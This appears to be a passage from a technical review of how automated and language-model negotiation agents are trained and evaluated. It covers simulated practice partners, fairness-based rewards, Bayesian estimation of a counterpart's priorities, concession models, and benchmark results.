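The buying agent opened low and kept bargaining, while the selling agent rejected most first offers, especially generous ones. A buyer who offers $95 for a $100 item is probably willing to pay $100, and a refusal makes the price seem firm. Human buyers often responded by paying the full list price. Human sellers tend to ignore what an opening offer reveals about the buyer.

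These agents also practised against a model of people, but they avoided the worst problems seen in DealOrNoDeal. One likely reason is that more than half of the eBay exchanges ended without a deal, so the simulator had plenty of refusals to learn from. Another is that Green and Plunkett allowed their agents to make only offers that were common in the records. People never offer $0, so a simulator trained on their behaviour might respond to such an offer in any way, even by accepting it. eBay's limit of three offers a side also kept the agents from reaching situations very different from those in the records.

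The simulator still can't account for what a message says, because the records show only whether an offer came with one. If people tend to accept offers with polite messages and refuse offers with rude ones, the simulator will produce a mixture of acceptances and refusals whatever the tone, and the agent can't learn to be polite.

A developer could penalise unusual offers instead of banning them. Green and Plunkett report that this works badly in practice, because standard algorithms alternate between increasing the reward and reducing the penalty. They see more promise in offline reinforcement learning, which estimates the long-run value of each move directly from recorded outcomes, then picks the best move that a person would plausibly make.

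### Asking an expert about unfamiliar moves

Restricting an agent to common offers makes its simulated partner more reliable but prevents the agent from discovering new strategies. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) let the agent try unfamiliar moves and taught the simulated partner to answer them.

Kwon and colleagues found that existing agents could achieve high utility or cooperation but not both. Agents trained to imitate people conceded too much, while those trained by reinforcement learning kept repeating the same unfair proposals. The researchers attributed this repetition to the frozen copy that the learners practised against. Its training data contained no such behaviour, so it had no sensible response that would discourage the learner.

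Their agents played DealOrNoDeal with five kinds of dialogue act: propose, insist, agree, disagree and end. To test the method on poor data, the researchers selected human dialogues in which fewer than half of the acts were distinct. Both the learner and its partner started by imitating these dialogues, which contained a lot of agreement.

After a batch of practice negotiations, the partner's network calculates how likely it would have considered each of the learner's moves. The least likely move sets the novelty score for the whole negotiation:

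*s* = the lowest value of log *p*(move | earlier moves, learner's items and values)

If a learner makes three moves with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.01, the score is log 0.01, or about −4.6. An expert takes over the partner's side in the 500 negotiations with the lowest scores and plays each one to the end against the learner. The researchers add these negotiations to the training data, retrain the partner and let the learner resume practice. If the expert refused an unfair demand or ended the talks, the retrained partner is more likely to do the same, and the learner loses points for badgering.

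Kwon and colleagues compared this method with imitation alone, reinforcement learning against a frozen partner, and reinforcement learning mixed with imitation updates. They repeated the training 20 times and tested the agents against the simulated expert. Their measures included advantage (the agent's score minus its counterpart's), the agreement rate, and the share of deals that were Pareto-efficient.

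Plain reinforcement learning produced the largest advantage but the fewest agreements and the lowest share of efficient deals. Imitation and the mixed method produced more agreements and a higher share of efficient deals, but a smaller advantage. The new method kept a high advantage and did better than plain reinforcement learning on agreement and efficiency.

Cooperation improved only modestly. The new agent and its counterpart reached the highest possible joint score in 4% of negotiations, compared with 3% for reinforcement learning, 6% for the mixed method and 7% for imitation. The two sides scored equally in 5%, 4%, 7% and 8% of negotiations respectively. On these measures, the new agent was closer to the aggressive agent than to the cooperative ones. In later rounds, the practice partner recognised more of the learner's moves, so the expert contributed less to each negotiation and the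 partner's deals became less efficient.

The researchers then had 101 people negotiate with each agent. The new agent again gained a larger advantage than the mixed one and made more efficient deals than the plain reinforcement learner. But all the agents, including the expert, scored lower on average than the people they faced. Participants rated the new agent as fair and said they would like it to represent them. They also rated it the easiest to push around, so its popularity is poor evidence of bargaining skill.

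In further tests of where the gains came from, the new method learned to win favourable deals even when it started with no human data, while ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved. When the learner itself trained on the expert's dialogues, it became more cooperative but gained less for itself. Giving an ordinary learner a bonus for Pareto-efficient deals raised the agreement rate but made the deals less efficient, possibly because it received the bonus too rarely to learn from it.

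The rule for choosing which negotiations to send to the expert beat random selection when the agents started from nothing, but did worse than random selection when they started from more varied human data. Kwon and colleagues suggest that when the learner already resembles the expert, its most unusual negotiations tend to be poor ones, which are less useful to learn from.

The expert in these experiments was itself an imitation model, trained on the full set of DealOrNoDeal dialogues, so it was much like the overly agreeable partner that Chawla and colleagues criticise. The results show that a learner given unusually poor data can catch up with help from a model trained on ordinary data, but not how much further it would get with a human expert.

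Kwon and colleagues intended to use human annotators eventually, and estimated that each annotation would take less than a minute. Fifty crowd workers doing ten each could finish a round of 500 in about ten minutes. At the $9.50 an hour that the study's participants earned, a round would cost less than $80, and training would also take longer. The cost is low because anyone can learn in a few minutes how to divide books, hats and balls. Annotators for an agent that negotiates supply contracts would have to understand the business, and their time would cost much more.

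## Changing the reward or the practice partner

Kwon and colleagues brought in an expert to teach an overly agreeable practice partner to resist. Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies that need no expert. One changes the reward so that the agent loses points when the two sides' scores are far apart. The other keeps the selfish reward but replaces the agreeable partner with a selfish one.

### A reward that depends on both scores

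In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for how much an outcome is worth to someone who dislikes inequality. For two players, it is

*U* = own points − *a* × (shortfall behind the other) − *b* × (lead over the other)

A player is never both behind and ahead, so at most one of the deductions applies. The formula was meant to explain human behaviour, but Chawla and colleagues used it as a training reward. This is possible in simulated practice because the researchers know both sides' values, even though the agent sees only its own.

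Setting *a* and *b* to 0 leaves only the agent's own points, the reward that produced Alice. The researchers set both to 0.75 for a fair agent. They also list a setting with *b* at −1, but only as an illustration. The table shows what several deals from the round with two books, a hat and three balls would be worth to Alice under each setting.

| Alice's points, Bob's points | Selfish (*a* = *b* = 0) | Fair (*a* = *b* = 0.75) | Illustration (*a* = 0, *b* = −1) |
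|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 8, 7 | 8 | 7.25 | 9 |
| 10, 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 6, 8 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 2, 10 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

With the fair reward, the 8–7 deal is worth almost three times as much as 10–0, the deal that pays a selfish Alice best.

When Alice is ahead, the fair reward is a quarter of her points plus three-quarters of Bob's, so an extra point for Bob counts three times as much as one for her. When she is behind, Bob's gains reduce her reward. The 2–10 deal is worth −4 to her, so she would do better to walk away, even though both sides would get nothing. This reward therefore favours equality, sometimes leaving both sides with fewer points.

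These preferences are strong by human standards. At a *b* of 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. Fehr and Schmidt described a population whose preferences would roughly fit the ultimatum experiments, and the highest *b* in it was 0.6.

Setting *b* to −1 falls outside the original theory, which requires *b* to be at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than *a*. A negative *b* describes someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist but left them out because they would have almost no effect on the experiments in question. They also thought a *b* of 1 very implausible, because a player would then be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead.

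He et al. had earlier tried a simpler fairness reward that depended only on the difference between the two sides' utilities. Under that reward, a deal worth 2 points to each side is as good as one worth 8 to each. Chawla et al. avoided this problem by including the agent's own points in the reward.

### Two rewards and three practice partners

A selfish agent can also have good reason to make fair offers. In the ultimatum game, for example, people refuse low ones. In the population Fehr and Schmidt sketch, a proposer who cares only about money does best by offering a third of the sum. An agent might learn this from its own score if its practice partner refused low offers.

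Chawla and colleagues tested both remedies together. They first trained two agents against the usual imitation model, one with the selfish reward and one with the fair reward. These two then served as practice partners for four more agents. This gave six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three partners. Each agent had nearly 16,000 practice conversations with a fixed partner. If a conversation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got 0 points, which represented a walk-away.

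The researchers then recruited 583 people, who each negotiated once with an agent, giving 90 to 103 conversations per agent. Participants received $2 and entered a lottery for fifteen $10 prizes, with odds that depended on their performance and effort. The prizes averaged about 26 cents a person, so people had little money at stake when they refused a deal.

In the table, scores count failed talks as zero except in the column for deals only.

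| Reward | Practice partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Agent's score on deals | No deal | Person's satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 6.32 | 5.2% | 4.24 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.43 | 6.0% | 4.33 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 6.12 | 5.2% | 4.23 |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 6.96 | 19.8% | 3.63 |
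| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 6.88 | 24.4% | 3.49 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 6.54 | 9.7% | 3.96 |

The stubborn agent described earlier is the selfish one that practised against the imitation model. Practising against a fair agent led to even more failed talks, probably because a fair partner also tends to give in. When the practice partner was selfish, the failure rate fell to 9.7% and people's average score rose from 4.70 to 6.18. Chawla and colleagues suggest that this agent learned to give in because stubbornness had so often earned it nothing during practice.

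### Is the agent with the hard partner superior?

The six agents' own scores did not differ significantly, so a client who cared only about points would have little reason to choose one over another. Chawla and colleagues nevertheless describe the selfish agent that practised against a selfish partner as superior to the other five. On average, it scored 0.32 more than the usual selfish agent but 0.14 less than the fair agent with a fair partner, which had the highest average, 6.04. Both differences could easily be chance, and the gap of 0.14 is about a third of its standard error.

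The evidence that the hard partner helped the people on the other side is much stronger. They scored 1.48 points more than people who faced the usual selfish agent, a gain more than three times its standard error. But the hard-partner agent has no clear advantage over the fair agents. The two sides together averaged 12.09 points with it and 11.91 with the fair agent that had a fair partner, a difference again well within chance. The hard-partner agent also failed to reach a deal more often than any of the fair agents did.

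People also liked it less than the fair agents, even though they scored more points. They rated it 3.5 out of 5 for likeability, compared with 3.8 to 3.9 for the fair agents and 2.9 to 3.0 for the other selfish ones. Its conversations averaged 6.3 messages, while those with fair agents averaged fewer than five, so people may have disliked having to argue for what they got.

The best case for the hard-partner agent comes from tests in which the six agents negotiated with one another, with 388 conversations per pairing. The usual selfish agent averaged 1.07 points against a copy of itself, while the hard-partner agent averaged 5.88 against its copy. Averaged over all six opponents, the hard-partner agent and the fair agent with a fair partner tied at 6.2 points. The hard-partner agent did better against the two most stubborn opponents, with about 5.6 points to the other's 4.7, but slightly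 worse against the three fair agents, with 6.7 to the other's 7.0.

The conversations with people also show that neither remedy produced a good bargainer. In one, a person asked for the hat and two of the three books, leaving the agent both balls and the last book. The fair agent trained with a fair partner accepted at once, which gave it 4 points and the person 8. The books were worth nothing to the person, so if the agent had haggled and got all three, both sides would have scored 8, and its fairness-based reward would have been 8 instead of 1.

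Chawla and colleagues present another conversation as an example of the hard-partner agent finding a solution that suits both sides. The person valued only the book, and the agent gave it up in exchange for the ball and two of the three hats. The agent scored 7 and the person 10. This was a good deal, but the person also got the third hat, which was worth a point to the agent and nothing to the person.

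### Selfish and prosocial contract agents

Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, had already varied both the reward and the partner in a game about contracts. Two agents decide which of six clauses to include. The clauses an agent likes total 12 points, and the ones it dislikes total −12. The agents exchange only lists of clauses, and they reach a deal when one repeats the other's offer. The talks fail after 30 offers without a deal.

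A selfish agent's reward was its own score, or −0.5 if the talks failed. A prosocial agent received its own score only if the deal was Pareto-efficient and left both sides with more than zero. Otherwise, including when the talks failed, it received −0.5. The prosocial reward doesn't favour equality, so an agent that scored 11 points to its partner's 1 in an efficient deal would still receive its full score.

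The researchers trained selfish and prosocial agents against each kind of partner. They also trained a mixed agent on the sum of both sides' scores, and it chose at every turn which of the other four agents would make its next offer. Then 38 colleagues played against all five agents, for roughly 100 games per agent. In this table, 1 is the highest possible score.

| Reward | Practice partner | Agreement rate | Agent's score | Person's score |
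|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 73.8% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 92.9% | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87.4% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Mixed | All four | 88.3% | 0.57 | 0.56 |

As in the experiment with books, hats and balls, the reward affected the person's score much more than the agent's. The agents' average scores differed by at most 0.04, while people scored about a third less against the selfish agents than against the prosocial ones. These averages seem to count failed talks as zero. If they instead cover only deals, the selfish agents did worse than the prosocial ones once failures are included.

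The participants' bonus may have raised the failure rate. They earned it for each game in which they outscored the agent, so a deal that left them slightly behind paid no more than walking away.

In Sunder and colleagues' study, training with a selfish partner did little to make a selfish agent more agreeable. One likely reason is that both agents learned at once. When two selfish agents trained together, one learned to concede and averaged 0.54 to the other's 0.69. The researchers used the higher-scoring agent in tests against unfamiliar agents. If they also used it in tests with people, those people faced an agent that had practised against a nominally selfish partner that conceded more and more. Chawla and colleagues froze their selfish partner, so it couldn't learn to concede.

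Two prosocial agents sometimes agreed on clauses that lowered both their scores. In one example, they scored 10 and 5 on a deal that included a clause worth minus one point to each. A selfish agent and a prosocial one, given the same values, left out that clause and scored 11 and 6. Overall, 94% of the deals between a selfish agent and its prosocial practice partner were efficient, compared with 86% between two prosocial agents. Sunder and colleagues attribute the difference to the selfish agent refusing clauses that harm it.

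The mixed agent learned to start with selfish offers and then make more generous ones, in the same order whatever its opponent did. It outscored people in 47% of the games that ended in a deal, and they outscored it in 45%. Sunder and colleagues conclude that it emulates human behaviour reasonably well. The similar scores are weak evidence for this, because agents can bargain in very different ways and still score about the same as people. The mixed agent reached efficient deals in only 56% of its games, the lowest rate of the five.

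### Fairness as a goal or as a means

To use a fairness term, a developer has to decide what counts as fair and how much of the agent's own score to give up for it. Fehr and Schmidt took equal payoffs as the fair outcome because the people in their experiments came to the laboratory as equals and got their roles at random. Businesses seldom start as equals. If Bob had an outside offer worth 5 points, the 8–7 deal would still give the two nearly equal scores, but Alice would gain 8 from it and Bob only 2. Researchers still use rewards of this type as a benchmark. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), for example, compares one with a new method designed for games with unequal starting positions.

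The setting of 0.75 would also be hard to justify to a client, because it rewards an agent that is ahead for giving up a point if this gains the other side more than a third of a point. Some clients may want to be that generous, but it is their money, so the developer shouldn't decide for them.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, train a language model on DealOrNoDeal and other games with a selfish reward, using a fair deal only to set the reward's scale. The reward rises fastest around a reference score, which is the most the agent could get from an efficient deal in which neither side would rather have the other's items. Alice's reference score is 8 points, and the formula would give her a reward of 0.35 for 6 points, 0.68 for 8 and 1 for 10. Bob's score doesn't directly affect her reward, so an 8–0 deal gives Alice the same reward as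 an 8–7 deal.

In this round, the curved reward makes greed more attractive. With an ordinary selfish reward, demanding all 10 points instead of taking a certain 8 raises the expected reward only if Bob accepts more than 80% of the time. The curve lowers that threshold to 68%.

Training against a hard practice partner requires no judgement about fairness. The agent concedes because stubbornness earns nothing, which suits a client who wants the best deal available. But it may stop conceding when the other side can no longer refuse. Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment in which people chose how much to pay into a common pot. Each dollar returned 40 cents to each of the four players, so paying in helped the group but cost the person who did it. When players could punish those who held back, about 80% contributed everything in the final round, but without punishment most of the same people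 contributed little or nothing.

Chawla and colleagues' hard-partner agent seems to have learned to concede to everyone. Against the fair agent that had practised with the imitation model, it averaged 6.85 points and its opponent 6.87. The usual selfish agent got 8.67 against the same opponent, so the hard-partner agent could probably have taken more. A more capable agent might learn to recognise who will walk away and concede only to them, which would be better for its client and worse for counterparts who give in easily.

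In price haggling, training an agent to avoid failed talks can also lead it to accept deals that are worse than no deal. Bergemann and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their agent less careful about refusing such deals, because it received zero reward both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a price beyond its limit. They suggest explicitly penalizing the agent for accepting such prices.

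A developer can also penalise failed talks directly, but this doesn't determine whether the agent gains by taking value from its counterpart or by raising joint value. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, rewarded language-model sellers for their own utility and gave them −0.3 for no deal. With a low learning rate, which makes each training update small, the buyer lost about 90% of what the seller gained when facing either of the two largest sellers. With the same reward and practice partners but a learning rate three times as high, the buyer lost only about half as much as the seller gained, so joint value rose.

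*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* concludes that training rewards alone can't reliably make an agent fair, and that a separate mechanism should enforce fairness when the agent chooses an offer. The fair agent that accepted 4 points when both sides could have had 8 is evidence for the first claim. But enforcing fairness requires knowing what a deal is worth to the other side, and outside a simulation the agent has to estimate that.

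A selfish reward with a hard practice partner seems the better choice for an agent that represents a client against people who understand their own interests and are free to leave. It leaves the client's goals unchanged, and it greatly improved the other side's results without measurably reducing the agent's own. It offers much less protection to people who can't refuse a bad deal or don't recognise one. Protecting them requires a fairness term or a rule that limits what the agent may do.

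Chawla and colleagues suspect that an agent would earn the most by practising against many kinds of partner and learning when to press and when to concede. They tried to train such an agent, but learning became unstable when the partner changed, a problem Lewis and colleagues had also encountered. The conversations may have been too short for the agent to work out what kind of partner it had, since people exchange fewer than seven messages on average in DealOrNoDeal.

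## Estimating an unknown counterpart's priorities and strategy

A deployed agent can learn about its counterpart only from offers and messages. It has to use these to estimate what the counterpart values, how it will concede as the talks go on, and which offers it will accept.

These unknowns are easy to confuse. A counterpart that still demands all the firewood after five rounds may need firewood more than anything else. It may also be slow to concede on any opening demand, or it may have a good offer from somebody else. The agent should offer a trade in the first case, wait in the second, and improve its offer or leave in the third.

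### Inferring priorities from an offer

For example, an agent might play the campsite game from CaSiNo, which has three packages each of food, water and firewood. The agent knows that the goods are worth 5, 4 and 3 points a package to its counterpart, but not which good has which value. It starts by treating the six possible orders as equally likely. The counterpart opens by asking for all three packages of firewood and two of water.

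Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each order by the chance that a counterpart with that order would make this request, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The logit rule, used earlier to describe imperfect human choices, can give that chance for each of the 64 possible requests. With β at 0.5, each extra point a request is worth to the counterpart makes it about 1.65 times as likely.

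The last column of the table adds a second request, for three packages of firewood and one of water.

| Counterpart's order | Value of the first request | Probability after it | Probability after the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewood, water, food | 23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Water, firewood, food | 22 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Firewood, food, water | 21 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Water, food, firewood | 19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
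| Food, firewood, water | 18 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Food, water, firewood | 17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The chance that firewood is the counterpart's top priority rises from a third to 0.61 after one request and to 0.83 after two. The agent can already guess that the counterpart values food least.

### How a bluff misleads the update

All of this assumes the counterpart asks for what it wants. Suppose its true order of priorities is food, water, firewood, and that the agent values firewood at 5, water at 4 and food at 3. The opening request was then a bluff, and after it the agent gives the true order a probability of 0.02.

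The counterpart now offers to give up all the firewood in return for all the food and water, which raises the agent's score from 13 to 15. Under the priority order the agent considers most likely, the counterpart's score falls from 23 to 21, so the offer looks like a concession. But the counterpart's real score rises from 17 to 27. An agent that knew the true order could have held out for the firewood and a package of water, which would have given it 19 points and the counterpart 23.

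The second request gives the agent some warning. The same calculation raises the probability of the true order to 0.12 and makes water the most likely top priority, at 0.67. But a patient bluffer can avoid giving this warning by waiting for the agent to propose the trade. A higher β also makes the agent easier to fool, because it treats each request as stronger evidence. At β = 1, the opening bluff would reduce the probability of the true order to 0.002.

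Bluffing is also risky for the counterpart, which would have scored only 17 of a possible 36 points if the agent had accepted the opening request.

### Bayesian learning with several issues

In a negotiation over a job, the agent has to learn which issues matter most to the counterpart and which options the counterpart prefers on each. Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) gave a general method for this in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*. Because a negotiation typically has only 5 to 30 moves to learn from, they restricted the counterpart's possible preferences in advance.

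They assume that the counterpart's utility is a weighted sum over the issues. Each hypothesis contains a ranking of the issues and a simple shape for the preferences on each one: rising, falling, or peaking somewhere in the middle. The ranking fixes the weights, which are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 when there are three issues.

The method also needs an assumption about how the counterpart bargains. Hindriks and Tykhonov suppose that it opens with its best possible deal, worth 1, and concedes at a steady pace, so that its offer in round *t* should be worth about *u′* = 1 − 0.05*t* to it. If a hypothesis values the actual offer at *u*, then

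chance of the offer ∝ exp(−(*u* − *u′*)² / 2σ²)

In round 4, the expected value is 0.8. A hypothesis under which the offer is worth 0.8 gains probability, while hypotheses under which it is worth 0.6 or 1 lose probability. Under the logit rule, by contrast, a higher value always counts in a hypothesis's favour.

The method is weak against a counterpart that doesn't concede. If the counterpart repeats its best possible deal for four rounds, the true hypothesis, under which that deal is worth 1, becomes less probable relative to a false one under which it is worth 0.8. Hindriks and Tykhonov admit that steady concession isn't always realistic. They also warn that setting σ too low makes the agent overconfident about its counterpart's tactics.

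The number of hypotheses grows very quickly. With *n* issues and *m* possible shapes for each, there are *n*! × *m*^*n* hypotheses. With ten shapes per issue, there are 12 million for five issues and about 36 quadrillion for ten. To deal with this, the researchers update the weight and shape of each issue separately, using the current best estimates for all the others.

They tested the full method on a service contract with 810,000 possible deals. The learning agent scored 0.83 and its counterpart 0.76. An agent that conceded without considering the other side's preferences scored 0.64, and its counterpart 0.56. A third agent, which used public knowledge of the subject but assumed that all issues mattered equally, scored 0.78, and its counterpart 0.77. Knowing the counterpart's priorities can therefore help both sides, though all three agents faced the same opponent strategy. In a larger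 labour dispute with ten issues, the learning agents used the faster method and stayed about as close to efficient deals as the agent with public knowledge.

### Counting what stays fixed

A much simpler method is to count how often the counterpart leaves each issue unchanged from one offer to the next. If a job candidate changes the proposed start date in almost every offer but hardly ever changes the salary, salary probably matters more. Suppose that over ten offers, which give nine chances to change, salary stays the same eight times, holiday five times and the start date twice. Dividing each count by the total of 15 gives weights of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. The agent can also estimate the candidate's preferred option on each issue by counting how often each option appears.

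Counting requires no assumption about how fast the counterpart concedes, so it works better when the counterpart stalls. But an issue can also stay fixed because the two sides have already settled it, or because the counterpart doesn't care about it. The method also needs many offers. Software agents can exchange hundreds in minutes, but people usually make only a few.

### Fitting a concession curve

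To forecast the next offer, an agent also needs a model of how the counterpart concedes. The standard formulas come from *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998), which presents tactics for software agents that would bargain over services within British Telecom. The formulas were designed to calculate an agent's own offers, but an agent can also use them to model a counterpart, by finding the curve that best fits the offers it has received.

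In a time-dependent tactic, the price depends on how much of the available time has passed. For a seller whose prices run from a minimum to a maximum, the price at time *t* is

price = min + (1 − α(*t*)) × (max − min), where α(*t*) = *k* + (1 − *k*) × (*t*/*T*)^(1/*c*)

Here *T* is the seller's deadline, *k* sets the opening offer and *c* sets the shape of the curve. For a buyer, α(*t*) replaces 1 − α(*t*). For example, a bicycle seller opens at $140, will go down to $60 and has ten rounds. In round 5, the seller asks for $100 if *c* = 1, $137.50 if *c* = 0.2 and about $70 if *c* = 5. With *c* = 0.2, the seller makes nearly all its concessions just before the deadline, which negotiators call a Boulware strategy.

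Early offers often fit several concession curves equally well. A seller with a limit of $60 and ten rounds, conceding steadily, asks for $140, $132, $124 and so on. A seller with a limit of $100 and only five rounds asks for the same prices. The buyer can't tell them apart until round 6, when the second seller stops. The buyer may learn more about the seller's limit from the market price of similar bicycles than from the first few offers.

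Other tactics respond to the counterpart's behaviour. In relative tit-for-tat, a seller whose buyer has just raised an offer from $50 to $55 multiplies its own last price by 50/55, so $110 becomes $100. In the absolute version, the seller matches the $5 increase and asks for $105. A buyer can test whether a seller is imitating it by repeating an offer. An imitating seller will keep its price the same, while one whose concessions depend on time will still lower it. But the test uses up a round. Faratin and colleagues also let agents blend several tactics and change the mixture over time, so any single curve fits their behaviour poorly.

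### Predicting acceptance

A counterpart may refuse an offer that is better than its fallback because it expects a better offer later or finds the terms unfair. The agent therefore needs to estimate both the counterpart's limit and how likely it is to accept each offer.

Kraus describes two agents that model an unknown counterpart. QOAgent had a short list of possible counterpart types, such as one that cared mainly about the long term, and used Bayes' rule after every move to estimate which type fitted best. Its successor, KBAgent, also used a fairly small set of other people's past negotiations to estimate which offers people would accept and which they were likely to make. It met each person only once, so it couldn't learn from earlier talks with the same individual. In simulated job interviews and talks on a tobacco treaty, KBAgent significantly outscored people in both roles, while QOAgent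 did so in only one.

### How much an opponent model adds

*Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2016) surveys opponent modeling and discusses how to measure a model's success. One can measure how accurate the model's estimates are or how much they improve the agent's performance, and the two measures can lead to different conclusions.

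Much of the evidence comes from the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest begun in 2010 in which programs bargain without knowing each other's preferences or strategies. The 2011 winner, HardHeaded, estimated priorities by counting and conceded very little. When Baarslag and three co-authors compared opponent models in 2012, simple counting models did better than Bayesian ones. One likely reason is that competitors often don't concede in the way the Bayesian models assume. Another is that the contest limited each negotiation to a few minutes, so time spent on calculation left less for making offers.

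In 2014 Baarslag and colleagues recombined components from different agents, pairing one agent's rule for choosing offers with another's opponent model. The rule for choosing offers mattered far more than the model of the counterpart's preferences. This makes sense because these agents mostly use the model to choose among deals that are worth the same to themselves. The model can help an agent make its offer more attractive to the counterpart, but the agent still has to decide how much to demand. When the two sides want opposite things on every issue, or are haggling only over price, there are few trades the model can help the agent find.

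A poor model of the counterpart can be worse than none. An agent that has the counterpart's priorities backwards will keep what the counterpart wants and offer what it doesn't. The counterpart then refuses, or both sides settle for less than they could have had.

### Asking, and checking the answers

A language model can also ask the counterpart what it wants. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) turn the answers into evidence for Hindriks and Tykhonov's update. A language model reduces each message to a target and an attitude, such as "firewood" and "prefers". They set the probability that a party expresses a preference for an issue equal to that issue's share of the total weight.

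For the camping goods, this formula gives a 5/12 chance that the counterpart will name firewood if it is their top priority, 4/12 if it is their second and 3/12 if it is their last. On its own, such a statement raises the probability that firewood comes first from 0.33 to 0.42. If the agent has already taken the opening request into account, the statement raises that probability from 0.61 to 0.67. The formula therefore gives a single statement much less weight than an offer, which limits how far one lie can mislead the agent.

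Konishi and colleagues tested the method on six parties negotiating over a sports facility. Only 3 of the 720 possible deals suited all six. GPT-4.1 played every party in 500 negotiations per method. The error in the table is the lead party's average squared error in estimating the others' scores.

| How the parties estimated preferences | All six agreed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | 37% | – |
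| Language model guesses the scores | 32% | 163 |
| Bayesian update from offers | 56% | 189 |
| Bayesian update from offers and messages | 62% | 159 |

When the language model guessed the scores directly, the parties did worse than with no explicit estimate, even though its guesses were closer to the truth on average than those of the offers-only update. Konishi and colleagues credit their method's success to more even accuracy across the parties. But the offers-only update was the least even of the three and still produced far more agreements than direct guessing, so evenness can't be the whole explanation. Steadiness may matter more, because a Bayesian estimate carries over from round to round, while a language model's guesses can change each time.

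The benefit of reading messages is less certain. The gain from 56% to 62% is about twice its standard error. When only the lead party estimated preferences, the figures were 46% with messages and 45% without. The method also assumes that the parties are broadly truthful.

An agent can check a counterpart's stated priorities against its offers. A counterpart might say food is its priority but open by asking for three packages of firewood and two of water. That request is about ten times as likely from someone who puts firewood first as from someone who puts food first. The agent could then give less weight to what that counterpart says. Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a score for how reliable a counterpart's statements are, but haven't yet done so.

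An agent can also discourage lying by offering a choice between two deals that it values equally. If it values each package of firewood at 5 points, water at 4 and food at 3, it keeps 20 points whether it gives away two packages each of food and firewood, or two of water and one each of the others. A counterpart that values water most gets 14 points from the first deal and 17 from the second, while one that values water least gets 18 and 15. Either would lose 3 points by choosing the deal it values less to hide its priorities.

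*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) uses agents that represent countries negotiating tariffs and market access. Each agent keeps a short profile of each counterpart's trustworthiness, predictability and tendency to concede, based on how the counterpart behaves. A country that signs a deal and then fails to deliver loses trust, however friendly its messages are. Adding these profiles to an agent that already had a memory of past deals raised its average score on an index of economic health from 55.3 to 59.0. The researchers added components in only one order, so the profiles might contribute more or less in another combination.

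### Do language models work out whom they are facing?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test called TERMS-Bench, in which language models haggle over a price with a simulated counterpart whose rules are fully known to the researchers. The counterpart has a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A program sets its prices and determines when it accepts or leaves, and GPT-5.2 only puts those decisions into words.

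Four of the six counterpart families differ in whether their messages reveal their stance and whether their prices depend mainly on their hidden type or on the agent's recent behaviour. The other two behave erratically or apply pressure. Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no possible deal, and reported its estimate of the counterpart's type as it went. The table shows six of the models. The surplus share counts failed talks as zero but excludes negotiations where no deal was possible.

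| Model | Surplus share | Agreement rate | Error in estimating the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 0.222 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 0.251 |

Grok had the most accurate estimates of all 13 models but got only a middling share of the surplus. Gemini had the least accurate estimates but got a larger share than Grok. A fixed rule that made no estimates, and with each offer conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit, got 38.7% of the surplus, twice as much as GPT-4o-mini.

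Over ten rounds of talks, the leading models' estimation errors stayed level or grew, mostly because the models misjudged the counterpart's stance. Some of this may be a selection effect, since counterparts that settle quickly drop out of the later averages. Even so, a model that learned well from each offer should have improved somewhat.

All 13 models got a smaller share when the counterpart's wording revealed its stance than when it didn't, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure made them bargain erratically. The loss was smaller for all 11 models tested in a version based on Amazon prices, where a product's usual price gave them a firmer reference point.

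The researchers then gave some models the exact Bayesian probabilities for the counterpart's type in every round. For Claude Opus 4.7, this closed 1% of the gap between its earnings and those of a near-optimal program. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok, it closed 18%, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse. When told the counterpart's actual type, Opus 4.7 earned more than the program. The actual type gives much more information than the probabilities because it includes the counterpart's limit, which inference could not have established for certain.

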